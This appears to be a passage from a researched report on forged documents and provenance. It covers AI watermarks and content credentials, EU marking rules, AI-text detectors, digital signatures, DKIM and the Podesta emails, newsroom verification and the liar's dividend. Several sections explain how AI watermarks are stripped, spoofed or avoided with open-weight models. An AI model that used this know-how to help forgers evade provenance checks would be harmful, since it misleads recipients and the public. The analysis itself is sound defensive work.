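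If the string had 48 bits, an unmarked picture would match about 24 of them by chance. About one unmarked picture in 600,000 would match 40 or more. A screenshot could therefore corrupt eight bits and still leave strong evidence of the watermark.

Content credentials are cryptographically signed notes that a tool attaches to a file to record that it made or edited it. Anyone can check who signed the note and whether the file has changed since. The notes follow an open standard called C2PA, which camera makers and photo-editing software also use. They can hold much more detail than a watermark, but they are easy to lose because they accompany the picture instead of being part of it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that uploads, resizing, format changes and screenshots can all remove or break them, which is why the company also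 added SynthID to its images.

| What somebody does | Text watermark | Image watermark | Content credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies or retypes the words exactly | Survives | Lost | Lost |
| Takes a screenshot | Survives if someone transcribes the words exactly | Often survives | Lost |
| Converts or resaves the file | Survives | Often survives | Often lost |
| Rewrites or translates the words | Mostly lost | Lost | Lost |

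A text watermark survives retyping because it consists of the sequence of words, so a Claude-written letter keeps its watermark even when someone copies it out by hand. Retyping the iPhone memo in a word processor, however, removes the image watermark and every other sign that OpenAI's image tool drew the original.

### Which companies mark what

By December 2026 the three largest American providers all marked some text and some files.

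| Company | Text | Pictures and other files | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 Claude models, worldwide | Content credentials on formats such as PNG and JPEG | Anyone for files, approved organisations for text |
| Google | Gemini | SynthID on images, audio and video | Anyone for images |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, and business customers elsewhere who opt in | Content credentials and SynthID on images, SynthID on audio | Anyone for images and audio, approved researchers and expert organisations for text |

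Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, police, news media and fact-checkers among those who may apply to use the company's text detector. It warns that six of the older models may not mark text reliably under some settings. The Next Web (2026) pointed out in August that Anthropic had not published how often its detector misses a mark or finds one that isn't there.

OpenAI added content credentials to images in 2024, and SynthID watermarks to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. It announced its text watermark on 5 October in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), which calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations". The EU rollout was to take some weeks. Ordinary ChatGPT users outside the EU still get unmarked text, so a forger in London can have the chatbot write a ministry letter with no watermark in its text.

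Watermarks are easier to avoid with open-weight models, because the software that draws the tokens adds the watermark, and anyone who runs a private copy controls that software. On 2 December, Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* presented a new text watermark that the company detected in 91 to 95 per cent of 256-token responses, with a target false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. That beats the other methods in Mistral's own comparison, but a forger who runs Ministral 14B at home with ordinary sampling software would still produce unmarked text. GaussMark, another of the schemes that Dao and colleagues tested, puts the mark in the model's parameters, so a downloaded copy would include it, though retraining might weaken it.

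### Article 50

Companies introduced most of these text marks because of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Two of its duties matter for forged documents. Providers of AI systems must make synthetic text, images, audio and video machine-readably marked and detectable as AI-generated. Deployers, meaning people and organisations that use AI professionally, must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest.

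The provider's duty to mark AI output is more useful against forgers than the deployer's duty to label it, because forgers are unlikely to label their own fakes. According to DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026), a private person using AI non-professionally isn't a deployer, so a hobbyist who made something like the Burnham letter for fun would have no duty to label it. The company whose tool he used would still have to mark the output.

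The law requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible". It exempts tools for standard editing, such as correcting grammar. Organisations don't have to disclose AI-written text if a competent person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A ministry can therefore have a model draft a press release, have an official check it properly and publish it with no visible label, although the hidden watermark remains.

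The details are in a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, six independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 180 stakeholders, and companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance. Anthropic says the code has around 190 signatories.

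The law firm Freshfields reports that the code requires metadata that providers have digitally signed and time-stamped, and watermarks on free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Many forged orders and notices would be shorter than that. Another law firm, PLMJ, says that signatories must offer a detection tool, normally for free, but that the code deals separately with access to less reliable methods, including watermark detection in free-form text. This would explain why anyone can check an OpenAI image but only approved organisations can check OpenAI text.

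Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. Providers don't have to mark output produced before then. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. DLA Piper notes that open-source AI systems aren't exempt, but regulators would struggle to fine an anonymous person who turns off a watermark on their own computer.

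The United States has no such federal rule. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that California requires large providers to embed disclosures in images, video and audio, but not in text.

### Marks that come off and marks that people can forge

An ideal watermark could not be removed from AI text or added to anything else. Puccetti finds that current methods come close to meeting one of these requirements but not both.

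A digitally signed credential is very hard to forge, because only the holder of the signing key can produce a valid signature. But anyone can remove it, often by accident, and it only works in file formats that have room for it. A text watermark is harder to remove because it can survive some editing, but this also means someone can change the text's meaning without removing the watermark. For example, if Claude writes a watermarked note that accurately summarises a court's decision not to freeze an account, deleting the word "not" reverses the summary but spoils only a few of the hundreds of scores the detector uses. The detector would still correctly find that Claude had been involved, even though the false claim came from the person who edited the note.

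Attackers can also add a watermark to text that never passed through the model. United Nations University reports that researchers at ETH Zurich forged the watermarks of some published schemes on human-written text. Nobody appears to have shown that this works against Claude's current watermark, whose exact settings are secret. If it did, someone could try to discredit a genuine leaked memo by making it test positive for AI.

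Combining a watermark with a credential helps, but Puccetti points out that it doesn't close this gap, because an attacker can remove the credential and then alter the watermarked text. A watermark that broke at the slightest change would prevent the alteration, but ordinary copy-editing would break it too.

### False alarms from watermarks

Companies often say watermark detectors have a known false positive rate, such as 1 per cent. Dao and colleagues show that this figure can be an average over all the keys a company might have chosen, whereas the company uses one key for everything. If 90 per cent of keys never flag human writing and the other 10 per cent flag a tenth of it, the average is 1 per cent. A company that happened to pick one of the bad keys would wrongly flag one human text in ten for as long as it used that key.

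The tests used 1,000 keys for each scheme and reimplemented versions of the detectors, not the companies' live ones. Actual false positive rates varied widely between keys, and in the worst cases exceeded 40 per cent when the advertised rate was 1 per cent.

The detector that Google described for SynthID-Text has another weakness. It sets its cutoff by scoring a sample of ordinary human text, so the cutoff is right only for texts that resemble that sample. On Python code, the detector flagged too much with every key that Dao and colleagues tried. Code is repetitive and rigid, and so are many official forms. Among image watermarks, Stable Signature did badly on screenshots of web pages, which resemble memos more than photographs do. The test didn't include official documents, so the advertised rates may not apply to them.

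For detectors whose average rate is sound, there is a remedy. Suppose a company wants a false positive rate of at most 1 per cent. It can divide that into a 0.5 per cent risk of having drawn a bad key and a 0.5 per cent rate of false positives with a good one. Dao and colleagues prove that a cutoff equal to the product of the two is strict enough:

0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

The detector should then flag a text only if chance would produce such a high score at most once in 40,000 times. It would still flag the example with 80 green tokens, a score that chance would produce once in 450,000 times. However, the stricter cutoff makes the detector miss more marked texts, especially short ones. This remedy doesn't work for the SynthID-Text detector, because its cutoff comes from a sample.

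### Detectors that need no mark

Pangram, GPTZero and similar tools work without a key. Their makers train a program on many examples of human and AI writing, and it learns which features distinguish them, including how often certain words and constructions appear. Only this kind of check can catch text from an open-weight model with no watermark.

The best detectors of AI text have become good. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on a large set of texts of different lengths and subjects, written by people and by several models. The commercial detectors did better than the open-source one. Pangram had near-zero rates of both false positives and false negatives, and these mostly stayed low on passages under 50 words. It also handled AI text that software had rewritten to sound human. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5 per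 cent or less and still reliably detect AI text. The University of Chicago and Google's cloud research programme funded the work, and neither researcher declared a financial interest.

Informal tests in 2026 gave less consistent results. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) describes a blogger's test in which Pangram flagged none of 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* had published before 2024. The actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent. *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Pangram classified 44 per cent of the novel as AI when Brinsa ran it through the detector in blocks.

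Brinsa is a consultant writing about a client project, and one novel is a tiny sample. But if someone else can repeat his result, it would show the same weakness that Dao and colleagues found in a different kind of detector. Error rates measured on one kind of writing may not hold for another. Nineteenth-century whaling prose is very different from modern product reviews, and a ministry circular, with its numbered paragraphs and impersonal phrasing, also differs from them.

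Documents that a person wrote and a model polished are even harder to classify, because people disagree about whether they count as AI writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) distinguishes two ways of classifying lightly edited text, as AI writing or as human writing with assistance, and argues that error rates under the two aren't comparable. A detector that flags a memo a civil servant wrote and tidied up with a model would be correct only under the first.

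There seem to be no comparable accuracy figures for pictures of documents. Sightengine's 98 per cent for the iPhone memo is the tool's own score. It would mean that 98 of every 100 pictures with that score involved AI only if somebody had checked the tool against many pictures of memos. ZeroGPT's 1 per cent chance that the memo was authentic is even harder to interpret, because the tool had no information about what the Chicago office had sent its staff. The agreement between the tools is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the three that judge appearance may all have reacted to the same smooth texture. The SynthID result is a different kind of evidence, because it depends on a mark that OpenAI deliberately put there.

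### Genuine documents that AI helped to write

Even a detector that could always tell whether AI had drafted a text would give little help in deciding whether a memo was forged, because officials use AI too. Bhattacharya's cases of invented citations in government reports came to light only because nobody had removed the errors, and there must be many more documents in which a model made no errors. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned press offices that using Claude to clean up, translate or format their own releases could leave an AI signature in them.

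Anthropic explains that proofreading by Claude leaves little or no detectable watermark, because nearly all the words remain the writer's, but a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chose every word. If a foreign ministry has Claude translate a genuine statement into English, the detector will flag the translation as AI-made just as strongly as it would a complete fabrication.

Bayes's rule shows how this affects the evidence. The numbers in the next table are illustrative. An editor initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a memo is forged, and assumes that AI drafted 90 per cent of forged memos and 40 per cent of genuine ones.

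| What the editor learns | Share of forged memos | Share of genuine memos | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafted the text, and this is certainly correct | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| A detector flags the text; it catches 95% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text | 86% | 39% | 20% |
| No text watermark, when only 30% of AI-drafted memos carry a readable one | 73% | 88% | 8% |
| The picture has an image watermark | 50% | 2% | 74% |

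A correct verdict of "AI" multiplies the odds of forgery by 90/40, or 2.25. That raises them from 1:9 to 1:4, a probability of only 20 per cent. A merely good detector would give nearly the same result as a perfect one, so further improvements in accuracy would not help this editor much. Knowing how the supposed issuer works would help more. If the office forbade AI drafting and only 2 per cent of its memos broke the rule, the same verdict would raise the probability of forgery to 83 per cent.

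A missing text watermark barely lowers the probability that a document is fake, because much AI text never had a watermark or lost it in editing. Correctly establishing that no AI was involved would lower that probability to under 2 per cent, but no watermark test can establish this.

The last row shows why the iPhone memo is probably a forgery. Officials may well ask a model to draft a memo, but they type the result into a document and have no reason to use an image model to draw the page. A genuine memo would pick up an image watermark mainly if somebody later edited a picture of it with AI. The row is based on this happening to 2 per cent of genuine memos. If people routinely used AI to sharpen photographs of documents before posting them, that share might be 20 per cent, and the watermark would raise the probability of forgery only to about 22 per cent.

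Asking the Chicago office would do more to settle the matter than running a fifth detector.

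## Digital signatures and other proof that a document is genuine

A watermark shows that a model made something. An issuer can also mark its genuine documents so that readers can recognise them. A crest or stamp is weak proof because anyone who has seen one can copy it. A digital signature is much better because making one requires a secret number that the forger doesn't have, and a signature made for one file doesn't work on another.

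### A signature worked by hand

Suppose a court wants to send a bank the message "The court has now frozen the account". This example uses RSA, a common signature method, with numbers far too small to be safe.

1. The court chooses a pair of keys. It publishes the public key, which consists of the numbers 187 and 3, and keeps the private key, 107, secret.
2. It turns the message into a short number called a hash. Here *a* counts as 1, *b* as 2 and so on, and the hash is the remainder after dividing the total by 187. The letters add up to 384, so the hash is 10.
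3. It raises 10 to the power of 107 and divides by 187 again. The remainder, 54, is the signature, and the court sends it with the message.
4. The bank raises 54 to the power of 3, which gives 157,464, and divides by 187. The remainder is 10. The bank also works out the hash of the message it received. That is 10 too, so the signature is valid.

Now a fraudster changes one letter, so the message reads "The court has not frozen the account". The letters add up to 381 and the hash is 7, but the signature still gives 10, so the check fails. To make a signature that gives 7, the fraudster needs the private key. He can work out the key in this example because 187 is small enough to factor easily, as 11 × 17. A typical RSA key today has 617 digits, and nobody has publicly factored a number nearly that long.

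The hash in this example is also too simple. "The account has now frozen the court" contains the same letters, so the old signature would still match. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash. Changing one character alters about half of the 256 bits in a SHA-256 hash. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

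### Whose key it is

A valid digital signature proves only that someone with a particular private key signed the file. A fraudster could make a pair of keys and tell a bank that the public one belongs to a court. To prevent this, a company or agency that readers already trust checks the court's identity and signs a certificate that links the court's name to its public key.

Training slides from the US Government Publishing Office, which publishes federal laws and other official documents, use a driver's licence to explain why people can trust a digital signature. A stranger believes the licence because the Iowa transport department issued it and the state of Iowa stands behind the department. For the office's own PDFs, the slides show a chain from Adobe, the software company, to the certificate company GeoTrust and then to the Superintendent of Documents, who signs them. Adobe's PDF reader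 comes with a list of certificates to trust, so most people rely on Adobe's judgement without knowing it.

### Signed papers that few people check

GPO's signed PDFs display an eagle with the words "Authenticated U.S. Government Information". A reader who opens one in Adobe's software sees a blue ribbon if the signature is valid and a yellow warning if someone has changed the content. But many browsers open PDFs themselves and may not check the signature, in which case the reader sees only the eagle.

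The eagle alone doesn't prove that a file is genuine. GPO suggests that readers who want to add comments to a signed file print it to a new PDF, and warns that the new file keeps the eagle but loses the signature. A forger could make such a copy and then change the text.

There seem to be no public figures for how many readers check these signatures. *Digital Dotted Lines* (2024), a study of signing with identity apps, cites research in which many users could not explain what a digital signature is. Software can also wrongly report a signature as valid. In 2019 German security researchers found ways to make 21 of 22 PDF viewers, including Adobe's, show false content in a signed file. Another trick is to hide a second text in a document before somebody signs it, then make that text visible afterwards.

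An electronic signature or seal can shift the burden of proof in European Union courts. *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), usually called eIDAS, uses "signature" for a person and "seal" for an organisation, though the technology is much the same. A "qualified" seal requires an approved device and a certificate from a supervised provider. If a ministry uses one, courts presume that the ministry issued the data and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the contents are true. A qualified seal is a much better basis for a presumption than the printed seal in US Rule 902, which a forger can copy.

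### Codes that lead to a register

Digital signatures don't work on a printout or a picture, which is all many recipients have. Singapore's courts therefore keep an online register, and since January 2020 they have printed a QR code and a nine-character access code on the orders it covers. Anyone with either code and the case number can download the court's copy for free and compare it with their own (Singapore Courts, *Authentic Court Orders*, 2021). This works with a photocopy, a fax or a screenshot, because the recipient relies on the downloaded copy.

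Other countries have introduced similar codes after finding forgeries in circulation. According to The Star's *Courts roll out QR codes* (2026), all documents from Malaysia's electronic court system now carry one. India's Enforcement Directorate (2025), a financial crime agency that digital arrest scammers often impersonate, puts a QR code and a passcode on most of its summonses. But recipients can't check a summons until 24 hours after it is issued, excluding weekends and public holidays. If a summons is dated Friday, the recipient can't check it until Monday at the earliest, and a scammer on a video call would want the money before then.

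A forger can also print a QR code that leads to his own website. *DIY Fraud* (Rizwan, 2025), a report from the security company CloudSEK, describes an Indian network of more than 1,800 web domains that produced fake identity papers with codes leading to counterfeit verification pages. One site had generated over 167,000 documents, most of them birth certificates. The International Chamber of Commerce says in *Invoice legalisation* that it has also found a fraudulent site related to its own verification service. Typing the register's known address and entering the verification code by hand is safer than scanning the QR code.

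A missing code or signature is strong evidence of forgery only if the issuer puts one on every document it issues. Singapore's courts warn that an order without a code may still be valid, because their register doesn't include every kind of order. By contrast, a US law described in CyberScoop's *Wyden bill would require digital signatures for sensitive court orders* requires the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to sign certain subpoenas digitally and makes unsigned ones invalid, so a company can ignore them.

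In July 2021 three US senators proposed a similar rule for court orders that authorise surveillance, seize web domains or remove online content. *Wyden, Tillis and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Combat Counterfeit Court Orders* (2021), from Senator Ron Wyden's office, says that forgers usually paste in a judge's signature, and that the bill would help state and tribal courts pay for the technology. The bill would have covered the false county court papers that OpenAI described. ProPublica's *Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act of 2021* (2021) lists no later action than the bill's referral to a committee on the day the senators introduced it.

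### Why leaks are harder

Courts want people to be able to confirm that their orders are genuine, but a ministry has a good reason not to make its internal memos verifiable. Publishing a hash of every memo wouldn't reveal the text, but it would let anyone with a leaked copy prove that it was real.

Most internal memos have no digital signature, and a leaker's screenshot does not preserve a signature or content credentials. If a ministry signs 2 memos in every 100, a genuine leak will lack a signature at least 98 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for a forgery, so an editor can infer almost nothing from a missing signature. Even if the ministry signed everything but 80 per cent of leakers sent photographs, an editor who had thought the memo equally likely to be real or forged would lower the probability that it was real only from 50 to 44 per cent because the signature was missing.

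### Email and the Podesta leak

Email is the exception, because many mail servers sign messages automatically. They use DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), a system designed to stop spammers from faking the sender's address. The sending server hashes the body of the message, then signs a second hash that covers the first one and details such as the sender, subject and date. The receiving server looks up the sending domain's public key in the internet's address directory and checks the signature. The signature stays in the mailbox with the message, so someone who steals the email years later can get the signature too.

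In October 2016 WikiLeaks began publishing emails stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. One appeared to show that Donna Brazile, a senior Democrat, had given the campaign a debate question in advance. Brazile suggested that somebody had doctored it. Errata Security's *Yes, we can validate the Wikileaks emails* (2016) describes how Robert Graham downloaded the raw message and found that its digital signature was valid. When he added "MAKE AMERICA GREAT AGAIN" at the top, the check failed. He offered a bitcoin, then worth about $600, to anyone who could forge an email that passed.

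The signature came from the campaign's domain, not Brazile's, so it proved that the campaign's server had sent a reply quoting her, but was only indirect evidence that she had written the quoted words. In practice the difference hardly mattered, because to fake her message, a campaign employee would have had to invent it about a week before hackers got into Podesta's account. Brazile acknowledged in 2017 that she had passed on possible topics.

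Rosiak, in *Digital Security Test Shows Podesta Emails UNALTERED By Wikileaks*, reported that about a quarter of nearly 23,000 published emails passed a signature test and another quarter failed. The other half presumably had no signature to test. He wrote for a conservative outlet that had reason to welcome the result, but anyone can repeat the test. Failure doesn't prove tampering, because the signature also breaks when a mailing list adds its name to the subject line or a virus scanner removes an attachment (Specter, Park and Green, 2019, *KeyForge*).

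Even a valid signature identifies only the server that sent the email, not the person who wrote it. It doesn't show that the email is truthful or that the thief published the rest of the conversation. Someone who stole the server's key could also sign anything. Levine (2016), in *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered*, found valid signatures on a couple of the Podesta emails and saw no evidence that anyone had broken into Gmail itself. Jon Callas (2016), one of DKIM's creators, replied in the same discussion that companies treat these keys as low in value and leave them for long periods on servers exposed to the internet. He thought the most sensational passages were the most likely to be forged.

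Callas described a possible forgery, but nobody has shown that it happened. To forge a few passages, someone would have had to steal a key as well as the mailbox, and the campaign could have embarrassed WikiLeaks by producing one original that differed from the published version.

Keys can also become too weak. In 2012 Zachary Harris cracked Google's 512-bit DKIM key on rented computers and forged emails from the company's founders. The Clinton campaign's key had 1,024 bits. Nobody had publicly cracked a key of that length by 2016, but cryptographers no longer consider it safe. An old email signed with such a key is therefore weaker evidence if it surfaces today than it would have been in 2016, unless someone can show that a copy existed earlier.

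### Should old email keys be public?

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argued in 2020 that Google should change its DKIM keys regularly and publish the old private ones. Anyone could then forge a signed email with a past date, so a valid signature on an old stolen email would no longer prove that the email was genuine. Spam filtering would still work, because servers check a signature within minutes or hours of sending. Green argued that proof that an email is genuine makes it more useful to blackmailers if stolen, and that most users never agreed to provide such proof.

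One objection is that a thief who gets an email before Google publishes the key can have a third party record the date, and so prove the signature is real. Green accepts this but replies that most thieves take years of old mail at once. A more serious objection is that forgers could also use the published keys. Their emails would pass an ordinary check, and a blackmail victim might have to explain to a court or employer why a valid signature proved nothing.

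If old DKIM keys were published, the public would also lose a way to catch officials who lie about their emails. According to Specter and colleagues, some signatures in the 2016 leaks contradicted denials by Democratic Party officials. DKIM can also protect innocent people. If the hackers who added Alexei Navalny's foundation to stolen papers had released the original signed emails with the altered papers attached, the signatures would have failed verification, and Navalny could have shown this himself. If the old keys had been public, the hackers could have signed the altered versions.

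Green's proposal therefore helps most with private people's mail that nobody has a good reason to read, and is most harmful when the mail belongs to someone powerful. Some administrators have adopted it for their own servers, and diziet (2023, *DKIM*) released a tool that automatically changes the keys and publishes the old ones.

Changing keys by hand is risky, because a mistake can stop a whole organisation's email. Specter and colleagues designed KeyForge to avoid this. The domain keeps one public key for a long time but signs with a series of short-lived private keys, and publishes each one after a delay. In their alternative, TimeForge, each email comes with a proof that at least one of three statements is true:

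sender signed it **or** recipient signed it **or** the delay has passed

The proof shows that the sender signed the email, the recipient signed it, or the delay has passed, but not which of these is true. A recipient who gets the email at once knows that he didn't sign it and that the delay hasn't passed, so the sender must have signed it. After the delay, anybody can make such a proof, so it no longer shows who sent the email.

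### What a newsroom can do with an unsigned leak

Reporters who have no signature to check usually start with the source. Meeting the source lets them find out whether that person could have had access to the document. In June 2013 Glenn Greenwald, Laura Poitras and Ewen MacAskill met Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), in a Hong Kong hotel and questioned him about his life and work. The first document from him that *The Guardian* published, a secret court order for Verizon's phone records, would have been easy to forge. CBS knew the identity of its source for the Killian memos, Bill Burkett, but he had left the National Guard and could not reliably say where the memos came from.

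Reporters can also compare the leak with documents they know to be genuine. If they have the file itself, they can check how software built it as well as its wording. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (El Jakani, Rhazi and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on imitation French sick notes, because most certificates that people exchange have no digital signature. The program learned which fonts, software names and revision counts were normal for each of two invented issuers. It then flagged all 300 simple forgeries and none of 60 genuine notes. When the forger changed the date using a font already in the file, the program caught none of 60 forgeries.

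The test was smaller than those numbers suggest, because the program gave every note from the same issuer and forgery method an identical score, so 60 notes amount to about two separate results. But the comparison with known papers clearly mattered. When the same program used general rules instead of an issuer's own habits, it gave every note, genuine or forged, the same suspicious score. A newspaper with a few dozen PDFs from the right office could try something similar. It would need to know where the PDFs came from to avoid the mistake of *Stern*'s handwriting experts, who compared one Kujau forgery with another.

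The last step is to ask the agency whether the document is genuine. Even if the agency won't confirm that it is, its response may offer a clue.

| Response | If the paper is genuine | If it is forged | Effect on the odds that it is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the newspaper to withhold details | 30% | 1% | 30 times higher |
| Declines to comment | 60% | 29% | About twice as high |
| Says it is fake | 10% | 70% | 7 times lower |

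*The Guardian* got no comment on the Verizon order before publication. The next day the director of national intelligence confirmed that the order was real by condemning the leak. Editors still need to be careful about treating an official reaction as proof, because the American embassy's request not to print Field Manual 30-31B helped people believe in a probable forgery.

### What proof costs the source

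Asking the agency can also expose the person who leaked the document. In May 2017 the news site The Intercept gave the NSA a copy of a leaked report on Russian hacking and asked whether it was genuine. Investigators noticed creases, which suggested that somebody had printed the report and carried it out. Six people had printed it, and one of them, Reality Winner, had used her work computer to email The Intercept. A court sentenced her to more than five years in prison. The published scan also showed faint yellow dots, which some colour printers add to record which machine printed a page and when. Investigators could have used the dots, but did not say that they had.

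The details that help prove a leak is genuine often help identify the leaker. A reporter can protect her source by retyping the memo, but then she can't show anyone its layout, file history or signature. Signing every internal paper would increase the risk to sources if each official received a slightly different signed copy. An agency that logs searches of its register would also learn that someone had looked up a leaked order. Cryptographers can prove that a signed email came from a certain domain while hiding the names and most of the text, but a source would need a signed email and expert help.

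### Stolen keys and people without the tools

A thief with a court's private key could make forged orders that pass every check, and recipients who rely on signatures would be more likely to obey them. Under eIDAS, a revoked certificate can never become valid again. But a thief can backdate a forgery, so the court also needs trusted time stamps to show which orders it signed before the theft. Keeping the key in a dedicated device makes theft harder, but an insider could still use the device to sign a false order.

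Other people lose out because they can't make or read digitally signed documents. Gomes de Freitas (2026), in *The implementation and practical operation of the e-APP*, surveyed authorities that issue apostilles, which are certificates that make one country's public documents acceptable in another. Of 50 respondents, 31 issued electronic apostilles and 34 ran an online register. Those without a register most often blamed a lack of resources or infrastructure. Foreign recipients had refused valid electronic apostilles because they didn't know what they were, couldn't open or verify the files, or insisted on paper with an ink signature.

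Refusing every document without a digital signature would be just as unfair. A refugee whose birth certificate came from a small town office can't get a signed copy if the office has no signing software or no longer exists. Singapore's courts still issue certified paper copies on request, even though they warn that these are easier to forge than an order in the register.

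## How forgeries help people deny genuine documents

Few leaked memos carry a digital signature, so an official who wants to disown a real one can simply call it a forgery. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) called the benefit of such a denial the liar's dividend, though they were writing about AI-made audio and video of real people rather than documents. They argued that people who know convincing fakes exist have a reason to doubt real evidence, which helps a liar escape blame for something he did, even if he never makes a fake himself. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, they expected liars to become more believable as the public learned more about deepfakes. Teaching people about forgeries could therefore help those who falsely claim to be victims of one.

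### Doubt and loyalty

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, describe two ways a politician could benefit from falsely calling evidence a forgery. The claim may make people unsure what to believe, so that they give less weight to the evidence against the politician ("informational uncertainty"). Or it may give supporters a reason to unite against the opponents who supposedly made the fake ("oppositional rallying").

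Bashar al-Assad, then president of Syria, tried to discredit a report by Amnesty International by saying, "You can forge anything these days." Nobody doubted that Amnesty had issued the report, so he was using the existence of forgeries to cast doubt on its content. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, appealed to his supporters' loyalty. When recordings of him insulting women and Black people came out, he called them phony, although experts had confirmed they were real, and said his opponents were using them to hijack a ceremony for Martin Luther King.

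### Five experiments with real scandals

Schiff and colleagues tested both strategies on 15,287 American adults. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. All four had left politics. The researchers then showed each participant a response, chosen at random from those they had written.

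| Study | Date | Participants | Form of the scandal | False claim compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2021 | 2,503 | Text or video | Silence |
| 2 | April 2021 | 2,518 | Text | Silence |
| 3 | October 2021 | 2,996 | Text | An apology or a plain denial |
| 4 | November 2022 | 4,432 | Text or video | Silence |
| 5 | November 2022 | 2,838 | Text | Silence |

Participants said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. Among those who read about the scandal, a false claim that relied on doubt raised support by 0.19 standard deviations in the first study and 0.24 in the fourth. A false claim that relied on loyalty raised it by 0.15 and 0.21. Across the four studies that compared false claims with silence, the average increases were 0.17 for doubt and 0.21 for loyalty. These effects are modest, but they came from a single short statement. In the first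 study, 44 per cent of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who saw a false claim.

The loyalty strategy raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's own party and by 0.17 among people from the other party, who might have been expected to resent it.

Video was much harder to deny, and in three of the four tests the politician made no clear gain. The exception was in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, when the loyalty strategy raised support by 0.14. In the first study, the gap between text and video was only just statistically significant for either strategy (p = 0.048 and 0.041). The responses also differed slightly, since the politician called the video a deepfake but said the written story was false. Someone has to make a deepfake deliberately,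 whereas a written story can be wrong by mistake, so the claim about the video may have sounded less likely for that reason alone.

It is less clear whether the false claims made people disbelieve the scandals. In three studies the researchers asked participants whether they believed the story, and the claims made no clear difference. In the fifth study they asked whether the politician "really said" the words. Of those who saw no response from him, 44 per cent thought he had, compared with 36 per cent after a claim based on doubt and 35 per cent after one based on loyalty. The more specific question is probably the better one, but some people may also like a politician who fights back, whether or not they believe him.

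The third study matters most for Chesney and Citron's theory. A false claim of misinformation produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology, but only 0.06 more than a plain denial, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.167). The published figures imply a 95 per cent interval for that difference of about −0.03 to 0.15. Politicians have always been able to say "I never said that", and these experiments do not show that mentioning fakes makes the denial more effective. Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may work better now than they used to. Their study could not test this, because that would require varying how much participants had heard about fakes before they saw the denial.

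An official who truthfully says a memo is forged would use the same words as one who lies about a genuine memo. The honest official would presumably gain about as much support, which is a good thing.

### Why text matters for documents

A memo has no face or voice, so it resembles the written scandals more than the videos. If the results carry over, officials could deny a leaked memo more successfully than a video. But the text in the experiments was a transcript of the video that didn't show which news outlet had published it. Participants never saw a document with a crest and a reference number. These might make a real memo harder to deny than a transcript, unless people have learned that anyone can copy them.

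Reporters can sometimes support a memo with video, which seems to be the hardest kind of evidence to dismiss. For example, a named official might say on camera that she attended the meeting described in the memo. Video's advantage may be shrinking, because AI video has improved enormously since the experiments ended in November 2022. Between the first study and the fourth, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had already fallen from 22 to 8 per cent.

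A fact-check may also help. In the second study, a claim based on doubt raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, and a fact-check rejecting it reduced that gain to almost nothing. But the original gain was only borderline significant, so the fact-check had little to remove.

### Eighty forgeries and one check

It is reasonable to trust leaked papers somewhat less when forgeries become more common. Suppose 100 leaked papers on a subject are in circulation, 90 genuine and 10 forged. A reader who picks one at random and can't check it should think it 90 per cent likely to be genuine. If somebody then adds 80 equally convincing forgeries, there are 90 of each, and the probability falls to 50 per cent, even though the genuine papers haven't changed.

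Now suppose a reporter has a check that 90 per cent of genuine papers pass and only 10 per cent of forged ones do. She might ask a person named in the paper whether he received it. The likelihood ratio is 90/10, or 9, which restores the odds to 9 to 1:

1/1 × 9 = 9/1

Of the 90 papers that pass, 81 (90 per cent) are genuine and 9 are forgeries. Comparing the letterhead would not work, because all 80 forgers copied it.

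The table also includes an official who denies every forgery and two-thirds of the genuine papers. A denial from this official therefore reduces the odds that a paper is genuine by one-third.

| What the reader knows | Before the 80 forgeries | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 90% | 50% |
| The official denies it | 86% | 40% |
| It passes the check | 99% | 90% |
| It passes the check and the official denies it | 98% | 86% |

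Before the forgeries appeared, a reader who heard an official falsely deny a genuine document would still be fairly sure it was real, but afterwards the same denial leaves her thinking it is probably fake. Most of this change comes from the forgeries rather than the denial, so the official benefits from them even if he says nothing.

The calculation applies only to a reader who can't tell one source from another. If all 80 forgeries are on new websites, they are no reason to doubt a document that a newspaper has checked and published. Forgeries that nobody reads, like most of Secondary Infektion's, also give little reason for doubt. The liar's dividend is therefore largest for documents of unknown origin that no one can vouch for.

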